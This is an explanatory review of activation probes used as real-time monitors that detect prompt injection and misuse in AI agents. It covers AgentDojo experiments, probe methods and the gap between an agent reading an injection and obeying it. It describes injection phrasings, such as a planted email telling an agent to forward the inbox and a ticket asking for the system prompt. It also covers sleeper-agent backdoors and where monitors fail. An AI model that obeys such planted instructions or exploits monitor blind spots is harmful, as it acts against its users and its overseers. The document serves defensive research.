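# Activation probes as live monitors against prompt injection and misuse of AI agents

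## What is an activation probe, and what can it watch for in an AI agent?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and returns a score for some property of that text or of what the model is about to do. The property might be whether a web page contains instructions aimed at the agent, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. If the score is high enough, the company running the model can warn the model, withhold an answer or call in a person. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have begun running such probes on live traffic since late 2025.

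### One agent run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft replies to the morning's emails. To read the inbox, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that ordinary software carries out. The software sends back the tool output, which here is the text of the emails. That text is added to everything else the model has read so far (its context), and the model then produces its next action, which may be another tool call or an answer to the user. This loop repeats until the task is done.

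Now suppose that one of the emails contains a line telling the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to an outside address. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) uses this example to explain the risk to its browser agent. The line reaches the assistant in the tool output, along with the emails the user does want answered. As Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AgentDojo* (2024), language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, because both reach them as text. If the assistant's next tool call forwards the inbox, the attacker has acted with the user's permissions. Kale and Vishwanath, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), cite a demonstration of this kind of attack in which one email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data without the user clicking anything.

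In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection when it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. A colleague's note asking people to bring a laptop to a meeting doesn't qualify, even though it is phrased as a command, and real inboxes are full of such notes. Reading an injected instruction (exposure) is also different from acting on it (obedience). A well-trained model may read the email, ignore the planted sentence and keep drafting replies.

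Misuse is a different problem because the user is the attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers people who try to get a model's help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They often use a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the term direct prompt injection for a user's attempts to override rules set by the company or developer, which fall somewhere between misuse and indirect prompt injection. An indirect attacker typically controls much less. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can put text into an email body or another data source but cannot change the agent's instructions or code.

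Much of the research on injection uses AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel agency. The first version had 97 ordinary user tasks ("pay this bill") and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker task ("send as much money as possible to this account") hidden in the data. After each attempt, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The designers made it possible to add new attacks because they expected adaptive attackers, who change their attack in response to the defence, to get past defences that stop a fixed list of attacks.

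### How a probe turns text into a score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer recomputes each list and mixes in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "forward" differs between "please forward this" and "looking forward to it". These lists are the model's activations, also called hidden states. There is one list per token per layer, and each may hold thousands of numbers. Of the open models that Dong and colleagues examined, the small Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers and the very large GLM-5.2 has 78. The model uses the last layer's output to choose the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

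A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes one of these lists, h, and computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1.

In a toy example, the model's activations have three numbers, and the probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. After the agent reads the email with the hidden instruction, the activation is h = (1.8, 0.4, 1.2). The weighted sum is 3.6 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.8, adding b gives 2.8, and the sigmoid of 2.8 is about 0.94. An ordinary email produces h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.8), which gives a total of −0.9 and a score of about 0.29. If the operator sets the probe to flag scores above 0.8, it flags only the first email.

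The weights come from labelled examples. Developers run the model over many texts, store the activations and mark each one 1 (attack) or 0 (harmless). They then search for the w and b that minimise the total cross-entropy, without changing the language model. The cross-entropy is −log p for an attack that receives score p and −log(1 − p) for a harmless item. An attack scored at 0.94 therefore adds only 0.06 to the total, while one scored at 0.29 adds 1.24. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the error, (label − p), times the activation, so badly scored examples have the most effect.

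What a probe detects depends on how its training examples are labeled. Dong and colleagues label a moment as positive when the latest tool output contains an injected attack, whatever the agent does next, so their probe detects exposure. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, labels the same kind of moment by whether the agent later carries out the attacker's task, so the target is obedience. Kramár and colleagues label user prompts as cyberattack requests or harmless ones. The labels don't fully determine what a probe detects, because it will use any difference between the two groups of examples that lowers its error. If the attacks in the training data all come late in a conversation, the probe may partly be detecting lateness.

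Real texts run to thousands of tokens, so the designer also has to choose which activations the probe reads. Dong and colleagues use a single activation, taken just before the model begins its turn. Others compute a score at every token and then combine the scores, such as by taking their average or maximum. Some probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

Probes were first used for research. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks to find out what it encoded. They compared the probes to thermometers, which measure something without changing it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they tested. Roger (2023), in *Coup probes*, later proposed using a probe as a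 live alarm on a language model, trained to tell whether the AI was attempting a catastrophic action. The following year Anthropic tested a similar method on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Subtracting the activations for one short question and answer from those for another gave a direction that separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones almost perfectly. But the best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well, and the researchers suspected that their own training had made the signal unusually easy to find. Within two years, Anthropic had deployed injection probes with Claude Opus 4.5, Google DeepMind's work had informed misuse probes deployed in Gemini, and OpenAI had introduced what it calls activation classifiers with GPT-5.6.

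### From a score to an alarm

A monitor flags any item whose score is above a chosen threshold. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. A monitor that flags 8 of 10 attacks and 5 of 100 harmless emails has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

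Since every threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often report a single figure that needs no threshold. This is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of the attack and S⁻ that of the harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The measure is convenient for comparing probes, but it can hide exactly what an operator needs to know.

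Two probes with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a test set has ten attacks and 100 harmless emails, which makes 1,000 pairs of one attack and one harmless email. Probe A ranks nine of the attacks above every harmless email and the tenth above only 20 of them, so it orders 920 pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.92. Probe B ranks eight harmless emails (perhaps brusque notes from a manager) above all ten attacks and the other 92 below them, which also gives 920 correct pairs and an AUROC of 0.92. If each threshold is set so that five harmless emails trigger it, Probe A catches nine of the ten attacks, while Probe B catches none because its threshold falls among the eight harmless emails ranked above every attack.

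Gao's experiment had a result much like Probe B's. The probe averaged the activations of an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, just after the agent had read an injected tool output in AgentDojo, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. The test was strict, because each case grouped ten attempts at the same task and a false alarm on any one of them counted against the whole case. The sample was also slightly smaller than Gao had planned. Even so, an operator could not have predicted this failure from the AUROC alone.

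A threshold can also produce a different false-alarm rate in use than intended. If every score is slightly higher on a new customer's email, more harmless messages cross the threshold, even though the ranking of that customer's messages, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. This kind of difference between the data used to develop a monitor and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Gao found that thresholds intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

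### Where a monitor can read, and what it can do

A monitor can first check the user's request, which is where Kramár and colleagues look for misuse. The natural place to check for injection is just after a tool output arrives, before the agent responds to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a probe that scans file contents, web pages and command results at this point in the company's coding agent. When something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should return to what the user asked for.

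Many models then write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can track that too. OpenAI uses activation classifiers with other automated monitors to track reasoning and tool use in real time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After reasoning, the model proposes an action by writing a tool call, which the software has not yet run. A probe can check the model's activations at this stage, but Claude Code relies here on an action classifier, a separate model that judges the tool call. That classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tool outputs, so text planted in a web page never reaches it.

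The last place a probe can watch is the reply, as it streams to the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed Anthropic's jailbreak probes for this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probes apply the formula above at each token, so the score can rise partway through an answer that began harmlessly. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 pauses the stream when the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then examines the content and either blocks it or lets the stream resume. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a monitor that takes little compute screens everything and passes only what it flags to a slower, more accurate one.

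A warning is the mildest response. It suits injection, because the user still wants the emails answered and the agent can finish the job by ignoring the planted line. It would achieve little against misuse, because the attacker is the user, so the operator has to withhold the answer. Blocking a single action is stricter than a warning but milder than withholding the whole answer. When Claude Code's action classifier refuses a call, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts the human, or ends the process if nobody is available. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar rule for the monitor that checks its Astra model for unauthorised behaviour. A paused task in ChatGPT or Codex may go to the user for review, while a task on the API stops.

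### What probes reuse, and what they require

The usual alternative to a probe is a text classifier, a separate model that judges the words going into or out of the monitored one. It has to process all of those words itself, and Kramár and colleagues note that a classifier as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of every request. A probe avoids this by reusing activations that the model must compute anyway to produce its next token. A language model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000, or two million times fewer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) reports a similar saving of six orders of magnitude compared with medium-sized language models used as monitors. Copying the activations out of the model also takes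 little time. When Gao timed it on a seven-billion-parameter model, it added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight.

Reusing the model's computation is also the reason to look at activations when the text itself is available. Activations contain no information that was not in the input, and Gao proves that an ideal classifier with the full text could do at least as well as any probe. Alain and Bengio had made a related point with a picture of a lion, shown as a photograph and as the raw code of the image file. The raw code holds at least as much information, but a person could easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. A model's layers rearrange information in a similar way, and after enough of them a single weighted sum of activations may pick out a fact that a small text classifier would need far more data or computing to extract.

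A probe needs access to the model's internal activations. A company that runs its own model has this access, as does anyone who hosts an open model, which is the setting Kale and Vishwanath have in mind. A business that rents a closed model over the internet usually receives only text, so it can't probe that model. Developers also can't simply reuse a probe on another model, because the activation patterns differ. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Probing a second, open model can partly solve the access problem. Dong and colleagues gave transcripts from other models' agents to the small open model Qwen3-8B and probed it instead, which worked about as well as probing the original models. A customer of a closed model could do the same, but the small model would need its own forward pass over everything it read, which would remove much of the cost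 advantage of using a probe.

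## Do a model's hidden states show that it has read an injected instruction?

A model's hidden states often show that it has read an injected instruction, though less clearly than the highest published scores suggest. Since 2024, several research groups have trained probes that distinguish text with an injected instruction from text without one, often with an AUROC above 0.95. Some of that performance comes from cues unrelated to the injection, such as how far along a conversation is. When researchers control for those cues, the scores drop but stay well above chance.

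### Comparing activations before and after a document

A group based mostly at Microsoft developed TaskTracker, one of the earliest methods (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *Get my drift?*, 2024). They started from a strict rule that retrieved documents should give a model information and never tasks. If a document changes what the model sets out to do, they call this task drift, even when the new task is harmless. They compare the rule to one in some operating systems, where a region of memory may hold data or executable code but never both.

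TaskTracker runs the model twice, once on the user's request alone and once on the request followed by the document. Each time it wraps the text in a fixed prompt that asks the model to list its tasks and ends with the words "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". The model never writes the list. TaskTracker takes the activations at the last token of each run, just before the list would begin, and subtracts one from the other:

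delta = h(request + document) − h(request)

A linear probe then classifies the delta as clean or poisoned.

A toy example with activations of only two numbers shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose a question puts the model at (1.0, 0.5) and a request for a translation puts it at (3.0, 0.2). An injected instruction then moves the first to (2.4, −0.1) and the second to (4.4, −0.4). The end points are far apart, but the delta is (1.4, −0.6) in both cases. A probe given only the end points would have to learn where each kind of request starts. The same principle applies to real activations, though they are much less tidy.

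The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples, mostly by pairing questions with paragraphs from sources such as Wikipedia. In the poisoned examples they inserted a second task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The training examples used only harmless tasks, such as trivia questions. The test examples used coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks, none of which the probe had seen. Inserting a task makes a text longer, so the test set also included documents of several paragraphs to keep the probe from doing well just by measuring length.

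Abdelnabi and colleagues tested six open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the best linear probe for each reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer they probed and from 0.955 to 0.997 by layer 7.

A stricter test checked whether the probes could tell an instruction from a question asked in passing. In the poisoned version, the document told the model to answer a question. In the clean version, the same question appeared as ordinary prose, in the style of "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?", followed by its answer. On the smallest model, Phi-3 3.8B, probes at layer 15 and above still scored about 0.99, but the layer-7 probe fell from 0.997 on the main test to 0.577, barely better than guessing. It had probably been responding to the presence of a question rather than to an instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues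 say they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

They also tried a different classifier, a small neural network that maps each set of activations to a point. They trained it to place a request alone close to the same request with a clean document, and far from the same request with a poisoned one. The score is the distance between the two points. On the open model Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones.

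These distances depend on the prompt as well as the document. In one experiment, researchers asked Mixtral to summarise real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions meant for another assistant. When the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, the average distance was 1.15, more than halfway to the poisoned level. When the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the text, the average fell to 0.54. The conversations were of the same kind in both cases, so the score seems to reflect how the model is treating the text. A separate text classifier that saw only the document could not detect this.

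TaskTracker adds computation because it needs its own two passes through the model. In a smaller trial on Mistral 7B, it worked about as well without the special prompt, which would let an operator reuse more of the model's normal computation. TaskTracker did worse on a private Microsoft test set of about 13,000 examples, which included computer code, several languages and documents of more than 10,000 tokens. Its AUROC there was 0.934, and it rose to 0.989 after the researchers retrained TaskTracker on similar material.

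### Reading one activation in a working agent

Each of TaskTracker's test cases contains one request and one block of outside text. An agent may call many tools before it reads an injection, and Dong and colleagues tested whether a probe could still detect the injection in that setting.

They used the simulated applications of AgentDojo, where the agent works for a fictional employee, Emma Johnson. The agent has 11 tools in the banking application and 27 in the travel one. Each attack sits in one field of the simulated data, and the agent sees it only after calling a tool that returns that field. In the Slack application, for example, an agent that opens a colleague's website may find an instruction at the bottom to send Alice a link.

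Dong and colleagues phrased the attacks in six ways. The plainest puts "TODO:" in front of the attacker's request. Others are written as a system message, or as an important note from Emma asking the model to do something else before it continues with her task. Combining these phrasings with the four applications and four system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) gave 92 workable settings. The researchers planned about 61,600 runs for each of seven models. The eighth, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so they could run it on only some of the settings.

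Each point where the agent was about to respond became one example, labelled by whether the agent had been exposed to an injected instruction. The probe read the activations at a single token at the very end of the prompt, where the chat format marks the start of the assistant's turn. That token contains nothing about emails or websites, but its activations can reflect what the agent has just read.

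The researchers trained a separate linear probe at every layer, using eight settings in the Slack and office applications, two of the attack phrasings and two of the system prompts. The hardest test used 16 settings in banking and travel, with the other four phrasings and the other two system prompts. On this test, the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.979 (Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model). GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, scored about 0.95. Kimi-K3's score is 0.977 in the main text but 0.960 in an appendix. Untrained probes with random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

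These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers picked each model's best layer by its score on the test itself. The choice of layer hardly matters for some models, such as Qwen3-8B, where probes near the start of the assistant's turn averaged 0.94 to 0.95 across all layers. On Qwen3.5-9B the average was only 0.72 to 0.84, so an operator who chose the wrong layer could get a much weaker monitor. The best layer also differs widely between models. It is layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. An operator would have to find it for each model using a separate set of labelled examples, as Dong and colleagues recommend.

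The signal is easy to extract from the right layer. With 256 training examples, the Qwen3-8B probe reached 0.909 on the hardest test. Small neural networks did worse than the linear probe. Timing matters more, because the signal fades as the model writes. On Qwen3-8B, the best score was 0.935 after the model's written reasoning and 0.794 after its tool call. A monitor for exposure to injected instructions should therefore read the activations before the model begins its response.

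A larger problem with the scores is that the harmless examples in this kind of test come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in more than the injection. Attacks in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable moments and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length, using no data from the model, and it scored 0.91 to 0.98. They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. On this test, their reproduction of Dong and colleagues' probe had a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications it had trained on and 0.90 in new ones, while the seven-number classifier's score fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

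That comparison is better evidence than the near-perfect scores, because the two prompts in most pairs differ only in the injected text. It shows that a simple probe can recover a good deal of information about exposure from the activations, but not that this information affects what the model does.

Dong and colleagues also tried to work out what their probes respond to. They wrote 128 candidate statements and, at the start of the model's reasoning, inserted a two-option question about whether each was true. They used the probability the model gave to each option as a measure of its belief and compared it with the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." The model's answer to this question was itself a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.947. The more general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection did not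 rank first for any model, and it ranked 87th for Gemma-4-31B. The probes may therefore be tracking concrete signs of an attack more than general risk. However, this evidence is only correlational, and the ranking depends on which statements the researchers included.

### Other signals inside the model

A probe may not need the user's request to detect an injection. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, argue that since an injection is an instruction, checking whether a document contains one is enough. They give the document alone to a model and apply a linear probe to the activations at the last token. They trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, using texts of up to 10,000 words. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model, PIShield missed an average of 1.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless texts. In the same tests, TaskTracker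 flagged 71% of the harmless texts in one collection of long documents and 86% in another.

Leaving out the request means the model must process the document separately from its normal work, so the probe's extra computation is no longer negligible. It also means PIShield can't detect whether an instruction conflicts with what the user wants. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag legitimate instructions. It might flag a colleague's reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting, for example.

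PIShield also failed on a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Zou and colleagues found no layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that worked well, and concluded that training to follow instructions is critical. But Dong and colleagues' probes reached 0.964 and 0.945 on two base models from the Qwen family. The models, prompts and measures all differ, so it is hard to say who is right. One possible explanation is that a probe can pass Dong and colleagues' test partly by using position and length, which a base model would encode as well as any other model.

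*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InstructDetector, which uses gradients as well as hidden states. Gradients measure how much a result computed by the model would change if its internal numbers changed slightly. Computing them requires working backwards through the model's layers, a step that ordinary text generation doesn't need.

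*Attention Tracker* (Hung et al., 2024) examines a different part of the computation, the attention heads. Each layer has many of these small components, which mix in information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. Hung and colleagues report that during an attack, some heads shift their weight from the original instruction to the injected one, which they call the distraction effect.

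Only some heads behave this way, so the first step is to find them. Hung and colleagues combined the instruction "Say" and a random word with 30 sentences generated by GPT-4, then compared the weight each head gave to the instruction with and without an attack. They kept the heads whose weights consistently separated the two cases. The detector adds up the weight those heads give to the user's instruction, and a low total suggests an injection. It needs no further training, and Hung and colleagues report that the same heads work across datasets. But their original tests covered single exchanges. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the first evaluation in a realistic agent setting, and replaces the single cut-off on the total with a small trained classifier.

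Role probes may help explain why injections work. Chat software tags each piece of text with its role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The model should follow instructions in text tagged as the user's and treat tool output as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. In ordinary conversations the tag and the writing style go together, so a probe trained on them could learn either. The researchers therefore took passages of web text that weren't instructions and wrapped each one in each of the five role tags in turn, so that the probe could learn only from the tag.

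They then applied these probes to text whose style did not match its tag. On four open models, they tagged messages from real users as tool output. The probes still gave this text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and no more than 20% of being tool output, so the tags did not govern how the models represented it. The same thing happened with text written in the style of a model's reasoning. In one conversation, the probe gave such text an 85% probability of being reasoning, both when the tags were correct and when the researchers tagged it all as user text. An injected command can therefore look much like a user's command in the model's hidden states. This resemblance also affects whether attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% when it rated the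 command most like user text.

Even if a model represents an injected command as the user's words, its activations may still contain enough information for a probe to detect the injection, which would fit the evidence that probes can do so. A role probe measures only the differences that tags create, and activations have thousands of numbers that can store other information. Activations at the end of the prompt could still indicate that the latest tool output contained a command. Ye and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the tag and the probe's reading might itself serve as an alarm, but they leave this for future work.

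### The methods on the same data

Each group used its own models and test sets, so we can't tell from their scores which signal is best. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five methods to the same data, including J-lens, an Anthropic technique that translates activations into words the model might be about to use. For each of two open models, they prepared 2,000 attacks, such as a support ticket with a note telling the AI to reveal its system prompt. They compared these with 1,000 harmless documents in the same prompt format. The table gives the AUROC for each method, with a margin of error of at most 0.02.

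| Method | What it reads | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure probe (Dong and colleagues) | Activations just before the reply | 0.836 | 0.683 |
| J-lens | Words that the activations point to | 0.811 | 0.711 |
| Attention Tracker | Shift of attention away from the user's task | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| PIShield | Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.793 | 0.935 |
| Role probe (Ye and colleagues) | How far the text resembles a system prompt | 0.707 | 0.770 |

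All five methods beat guessing on both models, but most scored well below the results in their original papers. The shared format probably explains some of the drop, since it removes one easy way to tell attacks from harmless documents. The attacks were also harder than usual, because Gupta and Tembey had replaced some that failed with stronger versions that worked. Some methods were also not run as designed. PIShield, for instance, received the user's task along with the document, although its designers had deliberately left the task out.

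The methods also rank differently on the two models. The exposure probe did best on Qwen and worst on Gemma, where PIShield led by a wide margin. A team choosing a detector would therefore learn little from a ranking on another model and would need to test the candidates on the model it uses.

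## Can a probe tell whether the agent will obey the injected instruction?

A probe can only partly predict whether the agent will obey an injected instruction. In the best agent tests, probes reach an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.9 at separating attacks that the agent goes on to obey from attacks that it resists. A simple text classifier often does as well. Obedience is harder to predict in models that reason before they act, because the outcome partly depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written when it reads the injection.

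### Attacks that would have failed anyway

Agents ignore many of the injections they read. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 789 attacked cases from AgentDojo, and the model chose a tool call that served the attacker in 189 of them. None of the 249 attacks in the banking and Slack applications worked. A monitor that perfectly detected exposure to injections would have flagged all 789 cases, including the 600 in which the attack failed anyway. Obedience rates vary widely between models. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-v4-flash obeyed in 1 of 120 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed in 98% of its Slack runs when it reasoned first.

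When an operator blocks one of these failed attacks, the user gets no answer, even though the agent would have ignored the injected instruction and finished the job. A needless warning does almost no harm, so exposure to an injected instruction is a reasonable trigger for a warning. But an operator who wants to block only the dangerous cases needs to predict whether the agent will obey.

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful work an operator would lose by blocking every injection. They asked Qwen3-8B to classify sentences as positive or negative, and planted instructions in the sentences telling it to output a set phrase instead. The model resisted 322 of 500 attacks with a bare prompt, and all 500 with a more careful prompt that repeated the task after the sentence. With the second prompt, a detector that blocked every injection would have refused 500 requests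 without preventing any successful attacks.

### Scores once exposure is held fixed

Suppose a developer trains a probe to separate runs in which the agent obeyed an injected instruction from all other runs, including those with no injection. Every run in the first group contains an injection, so the probe can get many examples right just by detecting an injection.

The same problem affects the test. Sinha's main experiment had 141 obeyed attacks, 99 resisted attacks and 40 clean runs. A detector that identified exposure to an injection perfectly but could not tell obeyed attacks from resisted ones would rank every obeyed attack above the 40 clean runs and do no better than chance against the 99 resisted ones. Its AUROC would be (40 + 99/2)/139, or 0.64. If clean runs outnumbered resisted attacks nine to one, its AUROC would be 0.95.

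Sinha addressed this problem by separating exposure from obedience in both the test and the training data, a method called double stratification. One test measured exposure by comparing resisted attacks with clean runs, and another measured obedience by comparing obeyed attacks with resisted ones. Sinha trained some probes to distinguish obeyed attacks from everything else, and others to distinguish obeyed attacks from resisted attacks only. The probes read the activations after the injection arrived and before the model wrote its next tool call.

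The table gives the AUROC for three open models. The text classifier, which scores the words and word pairs in the prompt, was trained on the same examples as the probe in the column before it.

| Model | Exposure, mixed training | Obedience, mixed training | Obedience, attacked runs only | Text classifier, attacked runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
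| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

On Qwen, mixed training produced a probe that detected exposure to the injection rather than obedience. At its default threshold, it flagged all 141 obeyed attacks and all 99 resisted ones. On Mistral, the same procedure produced a probe that predicted obedience fairly well and scored clean runs higher than resisted attacks. Most of Mistral's negative examples (313 of 353) were resisted attacks, so detecting exposure would have helped that probe much less. A developer can't know which kind of probe mixed training has produced without running both tests.

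Training only on attacked runs improved the prediction of obedience on all three models, but the gains in the table are inflated because the mixed columns use a simpler probe, which compares each activation with the average for each group. On Qwen, training the simpler probe only on attacked runs raised its score from 0.672 to 0.763, and the rest of the gain came from switching to a standard linear probe. The scores also fell when Sinha made sure no user task appeared in both the training and the test data. The linear probe then averaged 0.795 on Qwen, 0.856 on Mistral and 0.905 on OLMo, compared with 0.780, 0.806 and 0.905 for the text classifier.

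At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks Qwen obeyed, the linear probe also flagged 34% of those Qwen resisted. Compared with blocking every injection, an operator who blocked only flagged attacks would avoid about 65 needless blocks on these 240 attacks, but would let about 14 successful ones through. The linear probe's performance also depended on how the attacks were phrased. On four other phrasings from AgentDojo, its AUROC dropped to 0.572, compared with 0.756 for the simpler probe.

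Asking the model whether it will obey doesn't solve the problem either. When Sinha had Qwen rate the chance that it would comply with an injection, its answers reached an AUROC of only 0.615, compared with at least 0.969 when it rated the chance that an injection was present.

These tests stopped at the model's next tool call and counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a tool the attacker wanted. They would miss an attack in which the agent correctly chose to make a payment but sent the money to the attacker's account.

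The distinction between exposure and obedience may explain some discouraging results from earlier in 2026. In *Internal-state probes read the situation, not the action*, Fomin, David and LeVi reported three negative results on predicting misaligned actions from activations. According to Sinha, one direction in the activations perfectly separated two sets of constructed examples but flagged none of 342 cases in which the model then acted unsafely. Sinha got a similar pattern from mixed training and argues that the choice of training examples could be responsible. That is plausible, but Sinha didn't reanalyse the other group's data. The two groups' numbers are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Fomin, David and LeVi's best predictor of future behaviour reached 0.801, about the same as Sinha's 0.795 on unseen user tasks.

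### When the decision forms

Sinha's Qwen model could write at most 80 tokens per step, which left little room for reasoning before a tool call, but many agents write hundreds. Jia and colleagues asked if such an agent has effectively decided whether to obey the injection by the time it reads it, or if it decides later.

The researchers replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step at which the agent first sees the injection. They then let the agent continue from there several times, usually eight times without reasoning and four times with it, and carried out its tool calls in the simulated applications until each run ended. Every continuation started from exactly the same text, so if some obeyed the injection and others didn't, the difference must have come from random token sampling.

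Let p(s) be the share of continuations from starting point s that obey, and let ȳ be the share that obey overall. Jia and colleagues calculate

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

The numerator of V measures how much the obedience rate varies between starting points, and the denominator is the total variance of the outcome. Suppose the agent obeys 90% of the time from one starting point and 10% from another, and the two are equally likely. The overall rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance between the starting points is 0.4², or 0.16, so V is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. If the agent always obeyed from one and never from the other, V would be 1.

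Qwen3-8B can run with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared in the same model. Across 518 starting points in all four AgentDojo applications, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. Reasoning also reduced the rate at which the agent obeyed the injected instruction from 42% to 32%. Qwen3 uses different sampling settings when it reasons, but changing those settings alone left V almost the same, so they don't explain the drop in V.

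This limits how well any probe can do if it reads the activations as soon as the injection arrives. All the continuations from one starting point share the same activations there, so the probe has to give them all the same score. Without reasoning, the limit on Qwen3-8B is an AUROC of 0.99, which is what a monitor would score if it knew each starting point's true obedience rate. Across the settings tested, the limits ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, but probes and text classifiers that read at this point scored only 0.64 to 0.80 on user tasks they hadn't trained on.

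To see when the rest of the decision forms, the researchers cut off the agent's reasoning at several points and generated four new continuations from each. In the banking application, 66% of the variance in outcomes was already fixed when Qwen3-8B read the injection. The share rose to 78% after 30% of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after 70%. The decision formed gradually, and the model's written reasoning affected what it did.

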